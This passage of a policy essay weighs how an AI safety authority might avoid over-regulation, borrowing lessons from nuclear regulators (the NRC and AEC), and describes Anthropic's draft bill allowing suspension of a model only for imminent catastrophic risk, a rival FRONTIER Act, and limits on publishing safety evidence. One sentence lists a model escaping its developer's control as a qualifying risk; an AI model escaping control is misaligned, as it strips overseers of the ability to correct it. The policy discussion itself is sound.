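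Rules written in the weeks after an incident could be set to expire unless the authority renewed them. This would be especially useful if a halt requires both an incident and weak demand, since it would stop emergency rules from outlasting the emergency and still being in force when demand fell. But letting a rule expire doesn't remove the danger it addressed, and the NRC was right to keep requiring instruments that show whether a relief valve has closed.

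Congress could also require the authority to count the benefits that people lose while they wait, as it did for the NRC in 2024. The authority would then have to consider patients and businesses as well as possible victims of an accident. It should count only the advantage of the new system over those already approved, or it will greatly exaggerate the loss from delay. But it would have to get most of its figures from developers, who have an incentive to inflate them. An authority that promotes a technology's benefits while judging its safety could end up like the AEC.

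Anthropic has proposed a more drastic protection against ratcheting. Its draft bill, as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge for one.

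Developers would not need approval under this bill, so the government could not stop a model by taking too long to decide. But imminent harm is hard to prove before anyone has used a system, and the harm may have started by the time the evidence is good enough for a judge. Anthropic would also be subject to the law it is drafting. A rival House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would authorize the government to halt dangerous models, according to The News.

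Clear thresholds and published reasons would be useful whatever stopped the reactors. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that the government can already impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without either. But publishing reasons may be difficult. Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence but redacted most of what METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. An authority with the same access could still be unable to show the public why it had approved a system or held it back.
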